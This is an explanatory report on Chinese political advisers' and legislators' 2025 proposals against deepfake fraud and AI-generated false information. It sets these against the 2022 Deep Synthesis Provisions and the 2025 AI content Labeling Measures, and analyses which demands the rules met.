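# CPPCC proposals on deepfakes, AI face-swap fraud and AI content labeling

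## The CPPCC, its proposals, and China's 2022 rules on synthetic media

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. Its National Committee meets in Beijing each March alongside the National People's Congress (NPC), the country's legislature, and together the meetings are called the Two Sessions. At the 2025 and 2026 meetings, several CPPCC members asked for action against deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, images or video that convincingly imitate a real person or event. They were worried about scams that use a copied face or voice and about false news made with AI, and they wanted dedicated laws, closer supervision and more responsibility for platforms.

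The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, had already issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions with two ministries in November 2022, and more detailed Labeling Measures followed in March 2025. It is therefore unclear whether the CPPCC members influenced policy or asked for things that regulators were already doing. The answer depends partly on what a CPPCC proposal is and what the 2022 rules covered.

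### An advisory body beside a legislature

The CPPCC's first plenary session, in September 1949, acted in place of a national congress and declared the founding of the People's Republic. The CPPCC has been a consultative body since the first NPC convened in 1954. The CPPCC National Committee's *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English text of the 2018 revision, lists three functions: political consultation, democratic oversight, and participation in and deliberation of state affairs. In practice, all three mean giving advice, and even "oversight" consists of comments, criticisms and suggestions. Article 2 puts the leadership of the Communist Party first among the body's working principles.

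Members come from 34 "parties and circles", according to iChongqing's *CPPCC members submit proposals* (2022), including the Communist Party, the smaller legal parties, mass organisations, ethnic minorities, Hong Kong, Macao and a range of professions. The leadership of the outgoing National Committee reviews the candidates, and its Standing Committee settles the list through consultation rather than by election. Members should have "the necessary social influence", which helps explain why they include well-known performers such as the actor Jin Dong, who in 2025 spoke about scammers imitating him. Article 35 forbids members to use their seats for private interests. A celebrity who asks for rules against impersonating celebrities may come close to breaching it, but probably doesn't if fans are the ones losing money.

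*全国两会知多少* (Wu, 2026), a guide to the Two Sessions for young readers, compares the NPC and the CPPCC. The NPC had 2,878 deputies in 2026. They are elected, submit motions and suggestions, and deliberate on work reports and bills. The CPPCC had 2,125 members, who submit proposals and only "discuss" the reports and bills. CPPCC members also attend the NPC session, but they cannot vote.

An NPC motion needs the backing of at least 30 deputies, a provincial delegation or one of several state organs, and it becomes binding once the NPC adopts it. A single CPPCC member can submit a proposal, but it is never binding, even if adopted, as China Daily's *议案与提案 motion&proposal* (2010) explained.

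NPC deputies' suggestions are handled much like CPPCC proposals, as both go to government departments for a reply. State Council departments handled 8,754 suggestions and 4,868 proposals in 2025, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026). Because the processes are similar, it is easy to credit the wrong body. Wu's guide quotes a CPPCC member on quantum computing and then three NPC deputies on AI face-swapping. In Chinese, the title after the name distinguishes them, with *daibiao* (代表) for a deputy and *weiyuan* (委员) for a CPPCC member.

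### From submission to reply

According to the CPPCC National Committee, a proposal can come from members writing singly or jointly, a group during the plenary session, a member party or mass organisation, or a special committee. The CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026) describes a process that runs from submission through review, referral and supervision to feedback. The National Committee revised its regulation on proposal work in August 2025. Provinces have their own versions, and the CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), which builds on the national regulation, is detailed enough to follow a single proposal through the process. Deadlines and some other details may differ at the national level.

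In Guizhou, a proposal must deal with one matter and contain facts, analysis and concrete suggestions. The member files it on an online platform, and a proposals committee reviews it. The committee can refuse it on any of thirteen grounds, several of which concern secrecy, court cases or complaints against named people. It can also refuse a proposal that offers no concrete suggestion, seeks to solve a personal problem of the member or a relative, or raises a problem that has already been solved. These grounds could easily apply to a loose complaint about deepfakes. The last one formally allows the committee to refuse a request for something regulators have already done. It is harder to know how strictly the committee applies it, since a member can nearly always argue that an existing rule has not solved the problem.

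Similar proposals that pass review are merged, and each original lead author is a lead author of the new proposal. The committee may send refused proposals to departments to read as "comments and suggestions". It may also withdraw them if the author agrees, and the author may revise and resubmit them.

The CPPCC National Committee had received 5,865 proposals by 8 p.m. on 5 March 2026, according to People's Daily's *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026), the official report on that year's review. It accepted 5,005 for handling, merged 451 and turned 409 into comments. Since it accepted about 85%, acceptance is no great distinction. Members, individually or jointly, submitted 4,502 of the accepted proposals, and organisations and groups submitted the other 503.

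In Guizhou, the proposals committee then works out with the Party's and the government's general offices which unit should handle each proposal, and picks a lead unit when several share the subject. A national proposal on AI fraud might go to the CAC, the Ministry of Public Security, or both. The 2026 session closed on 11 March, and the CPPCC National Committee (2026) held its meeting on handling the proposals on 30 March, attended by Party and State Council officials and the heads of handling units.

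The handling unit must then send the author a written reply. Under Guizhou's rules, the unit's chief must approve the reply, the unit must put its seal on it, and the unit must explain why if it does not adopt the proposal. The unit must also consult the author while handling the proposal. If the author says they are unhappy with the result, the proposals committee should advise the unit to reconsider, explain further or write a new reply. The procedure does not require a ministry to draft a law, change a rule or spend money, and an author who dislikes the second reply cannot take the matter to a court or a vote.

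Official sources report near-perfect handling rates for CPPCC proposals. CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025) put the rate at 99.9% for the 5,091 proposals filed since the 2024 session, and People's Daily gave the same rate for the 5,061 accepted in the following year. The term People's Daily used, *banfu* (办复), means handled and replied to, so it includes refusals. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市民政局关于2025年上半年市人大代表建议和政协提案办理工作的总结报告* (2025) counted 32 completed municipal CPPCC proposals in the first half of 2025 for which the bureau was a lead or joint handler. Of these, it marked 28 as solved or adopted, one as planned and three as "kept for reference". The bureau was grading its own work, on subjects far from AI, so the 28 should not be read as a success rate for proposals in general.

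Even when a CPPCC proposal is followed by a law, the proposal may not have caused it. *建诤言 出实招 聚共识*, a press feature by Zeng on proposal work, describes how Shi Guilu, a businessman and CPPCC member, proposed a law on barrier-free environments. Officials of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission contacted Shi and explained the work already done in recent years towards such a law. The law passed in June 2023, and Shi called it the best reward for his service. His proposal may have helped, but work on the law had already begun. Pekingnology's *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions*, a newsletter by an employee of the state news agency Xinhua, recalls that The New York Times in 2017 dismissed such submissions as usually harmless suggestions about pet causes. Shi's case does not disprove that, but it shows that a proposal can put its author in touch with the people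 writing the law.

All of this applies only to filed proposals. According to CGTN, comments and suggestions become proposals once the author has formally documented and submitted them. A remark in a group discussion or to a reporter has no handling unit and receives no reply, even if it is widely reported. It can become a proposal later, and Guizhou's rules let members convert speeches at plenary and consultative meetings into proposals. A news story that a member "called for" a deepfake law may therefore describe a filed proposal, a plan to file one, or just an opinion. A claim that the call influenced policy is weaker if no filed proposal can be found.

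### How the fraud works

Face-swap fraud uses AI to carry out an old con, in which the swindler impersonates someone the victim trusts. The swindler gathers pictures of that person and trains a model on them, and software then replaces the swindler's face with that person's during a live video call. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *以假乱真的AI诈骗* (2025) cites police in Ningxia, who said that the training takes many photographs from different angles but that a trained model can pass for the real person. Cloning a voice takes only a few seconds of recorded speech. Public figures are easy to imitate in both ways because so much footage of them is available.

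The scammer then gives an urgent reason to move money. In May 2023, police in Inner Mongolia disclosed that a man had transferred 4.3 million yuan (about $622,000) to a caller who used deepfake technology to pose as a friend on video, according to Global Times' *China's legislature to enhance law enforcement against 'deepfake' scam* (2023). The victim had looked at who was asking, which is how people usually check a suspicious request.

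In June 2023 Zang Tiewei, spokesperson for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, said that such fraud was fundamentally no different from the traditional kind, and that the Criminal Law and the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law gave ample support for fighting it. The second law also penalizes people who give swindlers technical help. Zang added that the legislature was still studying the legal issues AI raises. The official view nearly two years before the 2025 proposals was therefore that the fraud itself was already illegal, which bears directly on the later calls for a dedicated law. The Deep Synthesis Provisions address what the makers of the tools and the sites that carry the results should do before fraud occurs.

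### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*) on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The definition explicitly includes face replacement and voice conversion.

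Most of the duties fall on providers, meaning organisations or individuals that offer deep synthesis services in China. "Technical supporters", who supply the technology behind a service, share some of them. Users are the people who make, copy, publish or spread content with such a service. Article 6 forbids anyone to use deep synthesis for illegal activity, and forbids providers and users to make or spread fake news with it. It therefore already prohibited at least part of what a CPPCC member later wanted banned when asking for a ban on AI-generated false news.

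Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must review both what users enter and what the service produces. They must also have systems for preventing telecom fraud. If they find that someone has used the service to spread false information, they must rebut it, keep records and report to the authorities.

The consent rule in Article 14 requires providers and technical supporters that offer tools for editing faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. It does not require them to check that the user did so, which means a fraudster can dismiss the prompt and continue.

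The rules set out two layers of marking for content. Article 16 requires providers to use technical means to add marks that do not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires them to add a prominent label, in a reasonable position, where the content could confuse or mislead the public. This covers chat and writing that simulate a person, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and other services that significantly alter content. For remaining services, providers need only offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it. The Chinese text uses one word, *biaoshi* (标识), for both layers, but the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) uses "symbols" in one article and "label" in the next, which can hide the connection. Article 18 prohibits organisations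 and individuals from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either type of mark.

Regulators who find a serious security risk can order a provider to suspend new user registrations, content updates or other services. Article 22 refers to other laws and regulations for punishment, with heavier penalties where the consequences are serious. Police can impose public security penalties, and violations that amount to crimes are prosecuted.

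### What the 2022 rules left vague

The most obvious gap was the format of the labels. The Provisions do not specify the wording or size of a prominent label, or how long it must stay on screen. They also set no common format for the technical mark, so one company's software might be unable to read another's mark.

The rules are less clear about platforms that only distribute content. A video site with its own face-swap filter is a provider, but a site that only hosts clips made elsewhere does not obviously fit the definition. No article requires such a site to check uploads for marks or to label a fake that arrives without one, though it still may not spread illegal content or remove labels. Article 13 requires app stores to check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis apps and to act against apps that break the rules. There is no comparable duty for the sites where most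 people would come across a fake. The Labeling Measures of 2025 addressed both the format of labels and the role of these platforms.

The Provisions also set no fines. An official fining a provider for a missing label must take the amount from another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law, both of which Article 1 cites as a basis for the rules. Those laws cover much more than synthetic media, and the Provisions do not specify which penalty applies to which breach.

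## The 2025 proposals on celebrity impersonation and AI-generated false news

### Jin Dong and the fake Jin Dongs

The best-known CPPCC member to speak about deepfakes in March 2025 was Jin Dong, a 48-year-old actor with a large following among middle-aged women. Swindlers have exploited that following by impersonating him. The Star's *Chinese actor Jin Dong expresses concern over AI scams impersonating him*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post story, describes several cases. In 2020 a 61-year-old woman from Jiangxi province lost five kilograms and nearly split from her husband after falling for fake videos of Jin. She planned to travel 2,000 km to meet him because she believed he had promised her a flat and one million yuan (about $140,000). In 2022 a Shanghai woman in her sixties sent 200,000 yuan to a fake Jin for a supposed charity project. Shanghai police arrested eight people in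 2023 for cheating middle-aged women in this way.

The Star treats all of these as AI scams, though its account of the 2020 case mentions only fake videos. Ordinary editing and a dubbed voice may have been enough to fool the woman.

A later case, also from Jiangxi, is better documented because the police published an account, which appears in Huanqiu's *靳东最新回应* (2025). On 12 November 2024, a bank in the city of Yichun called the police about an elderly customer who lacked the paperwork for a loan and would not leave. The customer wanted to borrow 2 million yuan (about $280,000) so that a boyfriend, "Jin Dong", could shoot a film. The two had met on a short-video platform, where "Jin" had declared his love and posted a video using photos of them together. The officers saw from the customer's phone that the videos were synthetic, but the customer did not believe them. The customer gave up on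 the loan only after the officers called in a grandson, showed the customer news stories about fake Jin Dongs and made an AI picture on the spot.

The bank's paperwork stopped this loan, but a label on the videos probably would not have, because the customer still believed the fake after police officers had explained it in person.

Jin raised the subject in a CPPCC group discussion on 5 March 2025. According to the People's Daily quotation in Huanqiu, he said that AI face-swap videos had badly deceived some viewers who liked his dramas, that this was vile, and that he hoped for "better rules". The Chinese word he used, *guize* (规则), does not necessarily mean laws, but Huanqiu's headline said he proposed legislation on face-swapping, and The Star's said he sought "tougher laws". Sixth Tone's *Two Sessions* was closer to the quotation, reporting that he had "raised concerns" and urged stricter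 regulations.

He does not appear to have filed a written proposal on AI that year. Reports of his spoken remark give no title or text for one, though he may have filed one without telling reporters. Li and Liu (2025), in *Jin Dong*, report that his other suggestion around the session was that Chinese films and dramas should draw on shared human emotions to reach a global audience.

Some coverage also wrongly identifies him as a member of the NPC, which makes his remark look weightier than it was. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Spur Calls for AI Regulation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls him an "NPC member", although one of the Chinese headlines further down the entry gives his title correctly.

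### The proposals on false information

Two other CPPCC members planned written proposals on AI-generated false information. One was Gan Huatian, a professor at Sichuan University's West China Hospital. Fu, a reporter for the Financial Associated Press, gave the subject of Gan's proposal but none of its recommendations, so its merits are hard to judge.

Enzat Tohti's proposal is better documented, although the sources spell his name in four different ways. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) names "Enzat Tohti", a CPPCC member from Xinjiang. The English version of Fu's article names "Hainizat Tohuti", vice president of an association for Xinjiang's "new social strata", and describes his planned proposal on "Strengthening the Governance of AI-Generated False Information". Cheng (2023), in *Xinjiang adviser wishes youth to take advantage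 of new media*, gives nearly the same post to "Hanzat Tohti", and Xinhua's *CPPCC member shares Xinjiang stories through new media* (2025) profiles "Henizat Tohti". These are all the same man. The region and advisory body match in every source, the post matches in Fu and Cheng, and the subject of the proposal matches in Fu and Global Times.

Tohti makes short videos about life in Xinjiang and in 2023 called for a new-media industry base there. He knows the platforms from uploading to them, and stricter upload checks would affect him too.

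According to Global Times, he recommended that the authorities legislate quickly, strengthen regulation and make platforms more accountable. He warned that AI-generated falsehoods could infringe intellectual property and violate privacy. Global Times does not explain what the law should contain or what platforms should have to check. Its article and Fu's both date from 4 March, when the proposal was still a plan, so neither shows whether the CPPCC accepted it.

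Global Times cited pictures of a "buried boy" as an example of the problem. After a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet on 7 January 2025, a series of images spread online that seemed to show a child trapped by the quake. Cybersecurity authorities noticed anomalies, investigated and confirmed that AI had generated the images.

This harm differs in kind from that caused by the fake Jin Dongs. The boy was apparently invented, so the maker had nobody to ask for consent, and spreading the pictures did not in itself take anyone's money. The relevant rules were the labelling duties and the ban on fake news in the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which had been in force for two years by then. Tohti's call for quick legislation is hard to assess without knowing what he thought those rules lacked. His call for platform accountability has a clearer basis, because the Provisions put few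 duties on sites that only distribute content.

Li Xiaoxuan, a vice president of the China Association for Non-Government Education, wanted AI crime to be punished quickly and severely, judging by a headline in OECD's *Chinese Lawmakers Urge Stronger Measures Against AI-Generated Misinformation* (2025). Li was also a CPPCC member, although the entry's title refers to "Chinese Lawmakers."

It is unclear whether any CPPCC member filed a proposal on deepfakes before 2025. Cheng's report of Tohti's remarks in 2023 is about encouraging young people to make videos and does not mention synthetic ones. A proposal could have influenced the Deep Synthesis Provisions only if a member had filed it before November 2022, so the 2025 calls came too late.

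### Lü Hongbing's case for regulations on generative AI

Lü Hongbing, a CPPCC member and partner at Grandall Law Firm, made the most detailed legal argument. He asked for "administrative regulations" on generative AI. The State Council can issue these without an NPC vote, and they rank below laws but above ministry rules such as the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

He argued that making a law is difficult and slow while AI develops quickly, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). In an interview for Global Times' *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025), he added that the technology, the industry and the risks are all hard to predict. He therefore wanted China to start with generative AI alone and take a "small, fast, and agile" approach, while work on broader legislation continued.

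Lü drew on cases he and his colleagues had seen as lawyers. In one, scammers used AI-generated faces and voices of "old classmates". In another, families asked whether a former employer's AI video of a dead relative violated portrait, reputation or privacy rights. He also worried about chatbots that hold violent or otherwise unsuitable conversations with children.

Most of the remedies Lü described concern the companies that build AI models. He wanted them to filter their training data, remove inappropriate content from existing models by erasing data or retraining, have people recheck flagged material, and pay royalties for commercial use of copyrighted work. These measures seem unlikely to stop someone from imitating an old classmate, because a face-swap model trained on lawful pictures can still be used for fraud. His proposal that the regulations define the duties of service providers,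 users and regulators is more promising. However, deepfake scams were only one example in a much larger programme.

CPPCC members disagreed about how much new regulation China needed. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) reports that Zhang Yi, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, supported AI legislation but thought officials could handle urgent problems by interpreting current laws or issuing guidance. He also suggested pilot programmes, local legislation and ministry rules for particular uses. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, preferred the industry to police itself, as he told Zhu in *The slippery slope*. "You can't shut them down with every mistake or piece of misinformation," he said of AI models. Li Jinghong, a professor at Tsinghua University, planned to propose an AI Promotion Law, and listed illegal abuse of AI among several things that put the public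 off the technology.

### What NPC deputies asked for

Three business executives who sit in the NPC made overlapping suggestions, which the press reported in more detail. Li Dongsheng, the founder and chairman of the electronics company TCL, was the most specific about what the 2022 rules lacked. He told Fu that the existing rules did not yet form a system and had neither workable details nor clear penalties.

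Li wanted the government to issue labelling rules soon, with technical standards to make sure the labels worked. Platforms would have to require users to label synthetic video and audio when publishing it. According to Zhu, Li suggested that service providers that failed to label should face fines or lose their qualification to operate. He also told Fu that the government should define the penalties at once but could postpone applying them to give companies time to prepare. This seems a reasonable compromise for companies that intend to comply, but it would do little about those that don't during the delay.

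In October 2024, a series of videos used AI to imitate the voice of Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi. According to the Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2025), he suggested exploring a single-purpose law on problems such as face-swapping and voice imitation. The law would define prohibited uses, improve the rules on evidence of infringement and increase criminal penalties. He also wanted the state to support platforms in developing tools that recognise synthetic content.

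Zhong Zheng, the chief financial officer of the appliance maker Midea, was concerned about fake celebrities and experts selling things to consumers. She proposed mandatory warnings on AI-generated videos and stricter checks by platforms, according to Wang (2025) in *TCL, Midea Executives Propose Stricter AI Rules to Combat Deepfakes*. Fu adds that she wanted software and human reviewers to check videos in turn, and that she called for changes to the Copyright Law and related laws to protect original work and privacy. Copyright seems an odd place to start, because a fake doctor selling supplements harms the buyers more than the owner of the original footage.

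Global Times called Lei's and Li's submissions "motions", but Fu gives the title of Li's as "Suggestions on Strengthening the Management of AI Deepfake Fraud" and describes Lei's as a suggestion too. Only a motion can become binding, so if Fu is right, Li and Lei had little more formal power over the outcome than Tohti did.

Tohti and Li both wanted platforms to do more, but Li gave officials more detail to act on by specifying who should label what and what should happen if they didn't. The full text of Tohti's proposal may have been just as specific, and reporters may have left the details out.

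### Whether a new law would help

On 9 March 2025, Chen Gang, the Communist Party secretary of Guangxi and an NPC deputy, said lawmakers should deal with AI problems as they emerge but hold off on legislation until the technology matures (Zou, 2025, *Senior Guangxi official suggests using AI to combat telecom fraud*). He argued that premature laws could backfire if they proved unenforceable.

Telecom scams run from northern Myanmar have hit Chen's region, Guangxi, particularly hard. The scammers already break China's criminal law, so they are unlikely to obey a new statute requiring them to label videos. Chen wanted to use AI against such fraud instead. Research teams in Nanning, the regional capital, were developing anti-fraud models, and Chen asked China's top court and top prosecuting body to authorise pilot programmes, offering Guangxi as a place to begin. Chen was to some extent promoting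 a local project, and Zou reports no results from the models, so this alternative was no better tested than a new law.

Existing law had also proved more useful than some of the calls implied. Cao describes a voice-over artist who sued five companies after finding that online audiobooks were using an AI version of her voice. The Beijing Internet Court found that a cultural media company had given her recordings to a software developer without permission, and that the developer had used AI to copy her voice. It ruled that both had infringed her voice rights under the Civil Code. The case supports Zhang Yi's view that much can be done by interpreting existing law, since the court could apply the Code to a cloned voice without a chapter on deepfakes.

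However, she was able to sue because she could identify the companies. The people behind a fake Jin Dong take care to stay hidden, which Lei stressed as a reason deepfakes are hard to govern. Better evidence rules might therefore help victims even where the conduct is already illegal. Heavier criminal penalties would help less, at least until the police can find more offenders.

The labelling duties are a harder test for Chen's argument. *AI虚假带货“围猎”银发族* (郑, 2025) cites Zhao Yihan, a Beijing lawyer, as saying that some providers had not followed the labelling articles of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Chen could take this as proof that rules are easier to write than to enforce. Li could reply that providers ignored the rule because it carried no clear penalty. Li's explanation is more convincing for companies that operate openly in China, since regulators can find them and they have something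 to lose, while Chen's is more convincing for swindlers, who have good reason to avoid or remove labels.

A new statute was therefore not the obvious remedy for either group. Ministries could write detailed labelling rules without waiting for the NPC, and did so later that March. The best reason to want a law is that it can set heavier penalties than a ministry can, but neither Tohti's reported recommendations nor Jin's remark included this argument. According to Cao, the NPC Standing Committee promised only more research on legislation in areas such as AI.

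More than a year later, Beijing Daily's *AI高仿名人带货牟利* (2026) still named Jin among the celebrities scammers were imitating to sell goods. It said the law was quite clear and blamed the problem on easy money, cheap tools and platforms that could not remove accounts as fast as new ones appeared.

### Platform policing and censorship

There are good practical reasons to make platforms do more. 郑 reports that in late 2024 a fake livestream of the well-known doctor Zhang Wenhong sold nearly 1,200 protein bars, as elderly viewers who thought it was real forwarded it to family chat groups. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, told 郑 that many platforms can detect synthetic content with algorithms, and wondered how such videos still reached old people. A platform can also act against many fakes at once, and regulators know where to find it.

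A platform responsible for removing "false information" has to decide what is false, and in China that can easily become a political decision. A proposal by Chen Le, a businessman and member of the CPPCC's Shanghai committee, shows how far such policing could go. According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, he proposed using AI to review posts on "self-media", meaning accounts that individuals and small outfits run.

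Chen Le wanted software to monitor posts and reposts in real time for *baoliao* (爆料), a word for leaks and exposures. It would tag videos as "genuine exposure", "false information" or "privacy violation", and trace them to the original publisher. Platforms would borrow review systems from established news media, with state media among the partners, and the law would set stronger penalties. He presented this as a way to fight misinformation and protect privacy, but China Media Project found the political overtones "unmistakable". Software trained with the help of state media could tag a video of official misconduct as false, and the authorities could learn who posted it.

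Chen Le was one member of a city committee, and his proposal is not about deepfakes. It doesn't show that Tohti or Jin wanted anything similar. But Tohti also warned about false information and privacy and asked for more platform accountability, so the wording of any resulting rule would matter a great deal.

A rule can depend on whether AI made a video or on whether what the video shows is true. Software or investigators can sometimes tell if AI was used, as investigators did with the earthquake pictures. Li Dongsheng's labels and Zhong Zheng's warnings depend mostly on whether AI was used. Deciding whether a video is true often requires judging what happened, and the platform has good reason to follow the official version. Gan's and Tohti's proposals both concern "AI-generated false information", so they require deciding both whether AI was used and whether the content is false. Lü's regulations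 would go further, since he wanted "socialist core values" at their core, and a video can offend against those values without being fake.

The 2022 ban on fake news already allowed Chinese regulators to censor without these proposals. More liability would mainly change how platforms moderate posts. A platform that risks a fine for leaving up a fake, but faces no penalty for deleting a genuine post, will tend to delete anything doubtful.

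The fake Jin Dongs call for a much narrower duty. To find out whether an advertisement really features Jin, a platform can ask Jin.

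## The 2025 labeling measures and how far they answer the proposals

Ten days after the 2025 CPPCC session opened, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies released the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets out the practical details. In a Q&A published with the Measures, the CAC described them as a "normative document" that refines labeling requirements in earlier rules, including the Deep Synthesis Provisions. A normative document ranks below those rules and well below a law.

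### Visible labels and hidden ones

An explicit label is a mark that users can readily see or hear, stating that content is AI-generated. An implicit label is a technical mark in a file's data that users do not readily notice. The 2025 measures require explicit labels from the services that the 2022 rules already listed, such as face-swapping and voice imitation that could mislead the public, but set out the requirement in more detail.

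The standard, which the Cyberspace Administration of China put forward, requires videos to carry a written notice along an edge or in a corner of the opening picture. The notice must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, plus "generated" or "synthesised". Its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side and stay on screen for at least two seconds. On an upright phone with a screen seven centimetres wide, the minimum height is 3.5 millimetres. The Measures also require a notice around the player, which matters more because anyone who glances away at the start will miss the one in the picture. Audio can carry either a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short), which few elderly listeners are likely to recognise.

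The implicit label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information embedded in a file. It records the company that generated the content, a unique number for the item and the platform that last spread it. A value of 1, 2 or 3 marks the content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. The 2022 rules had no such common format, which was one of their clearest gaps.

The Measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are embedded in the image or sound itself. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, wrote in a February 2026 article that watermarks are robust but were not made mandatory because many small and medium-sized sites lack the technical skill they require (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*).

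### A face-swapped video from app to platform

If someone uses a Chinese app to put a famous actor's face on another person's body in a video, the app must add the visible notice and write the implicit label, with the value 1, into the file. If the user downloads the video, the copy must still contain the visible notice.

A user can ask the app for a copy without the explicit label. Article 9 lets the app agree, provided that its user agreement spells out the user's labelling duties and that it keeps a record of who received the copy for at least six months. The exception doesn't cover the hidden label, which should remain. This is sensible for a film studio, but it also lets a swindler get a video with no visible label by accepting the terms. The records could help the police find the swindler if the victim realises what has happened before the app deletes them.

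The user then uploads the video to a short-video platform. Article 10 requires the user to declare that it is AI-generated and to label it with the platform's own tool. The platform must also check the file, and Article 6 sets out what it does next:

- If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform posts a notice beside it stating that it is.
- If the metadata contains no such label but the user has declared the video, the notice states that it may be AI-generated.
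- If there is neither a label in the metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice states that the video is suspected of being AI-generated.

In all these cases, the platform adds its name and an item number to the metadata so investigators can trace the video.

When a user declares that content is AI-generated, the platform labels it only as content that "may be" AI-generated. This caution seems reasonable because users can also falsely declare real content to be AI-generated, for instance to discredit a genuine recording of misconduct. Article 10 accordingly bans forging labels as well as maliciously deleting, altering or hiding them.

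If the platform detects nothing, the video goes up without a notice. The user has then broken the rules, but the platform probably hasn't, because the system, according to Yu, does not oblige platforms to detect AI content. The Measures bring distribution sites into the labelling system, which the 2022 rules did not clearly do, but give them a poor incentive, because a platform with a weak detector has fewer videos to label.

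Even when every step works, viewers learn from the notice only that AI made the video, not whether the actor agreed to it. A correctly labelled fake of Jin Dong could comply with the Labeling Measures and still break the 2022 consent rule or the Civil Code.

### Penalties borrowed from other laws

The Measures contain no fines of their own, since Chinese law does not let a normative document create administrative penalties. Under Article 13, internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities punish violations using existing laws and rules.

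In April 2026, for example, the CAC found that three ByteDance products, the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, had not labelled AI content effectively (Chen and Cash, 2026, *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*). It cited breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 rules on generative AI as well as the labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). The authorities summoned the companies, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible.

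The CAC did not give details of those penalties. A warning is a light penalty for a company of ByteDance's size, though Yu had promised to deal strictly with platforms that repeatedly refuse to fix problems.

### Where labels do little

Labeling rules work best when the person posting AI content is not trying to deceive anyone. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI clip of a "new Maybach" in August 2025 and then heard from "old friends" who wanted loans. Wang thought nobody would have believed the clip a month later, when the rules would have required a label. That is probably right, because Wang had no reason to hide the label.

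A swindler on a private video call has a reason to leave a face-swap unlabeled. The victim sees a live picture, so there is no upload for a platform to check and no file metadata to read. A swindler who runs a face-swap model at home is not offering a service to the public, so the provider's duties do not apply. The man who sent 4.3 million yuan to a swindler posing as his friend in 2023 would almost certainly have received no warning under the 2025 measures.

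Public videos are easier to police, but their labels can be removed cheaply. Xinhua's reporters found sellers openly advertising the service, with basic tools priced at 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom work at thousands of yuan. Technical experts described removing labels by cleaning the metadata, converting the file several times and reposting it across platforms. Article 10 already bans supplying tools for maliciously removing labels, so the problem is enforcement rather than a gap in the rules.

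*AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (Li Wenlong, 2026) lists other ways to identify AI content: metadata, watermarks, software that looks for telltale patterns, and retrieval-based detection, which searches for a match among earlier AI outputs. All have drawbacks, and regulators tend to combine metadata and watermarks. China made only the metadata compulsory, which kept costs down but left the system dependent on the part that is easiest to remove.

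### What the 2025 speakers got

The table compares the main demands from March 2025 with the text of the Measures.

| Speaker | Body | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin Dong | CPPCC | "Better rules" on face-swapping | Partly met: labels, but nothing new on consent |
| Enzat Tohti | CPPCC | Quick legislation | Unmet: the Measures are not a law |
| Enzat Tohti | CPPCC | More accountable platforms | Partly met: platforms must check metadata but need not detect fakes |
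| Lü Hongbing | CPPCC | State Council regulations on generative AI | Unmet |
| Li Xiaoxuan | CPPCC | Quick, severe punishment of AI crime | Unmet |
| Li Dongsheng | NPC | Labelling rules with technical standards | Met |
| Li Dongsheng | NPC | Clear penalties for failing to label | Unmet |
| Zhong Zheng | NPC | Mandatory warnings on AI videos | Met |
| Zhong Zheng | NPC | Checks by software and then by people | Partly met: metadata checks only |
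| Lei Jun | NPC | A single-purpose law and heavier criminal penalties | Unmet |

Gan Huatian is missing because the press did not report what he recommended.

The Measures fully met two demands, both from NPC deputies. Li Dongsheng and Zhong Zheng asked for labels, which the CAC was already preparing, so this doesn't mean that deputies had more influence. Most of the unmet demands required action by the NPC or the State Council, and the CAC could not have granted them in a document of this rank.

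The legislature has since done little to meet these proposals. The law firm DLA Piper notes that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added a general clause on AI, effective 1 January 2026, but this falls far short of a law on deepfakes. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes China's approach as "small-incision", meaning that regulators write narrow rules for particular technologies and rely on existing laws as a foundation. Lü would probably like the speed of this approach, but he wanted the State Council to write the rules.

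### Whether the proposals influenced the Measures

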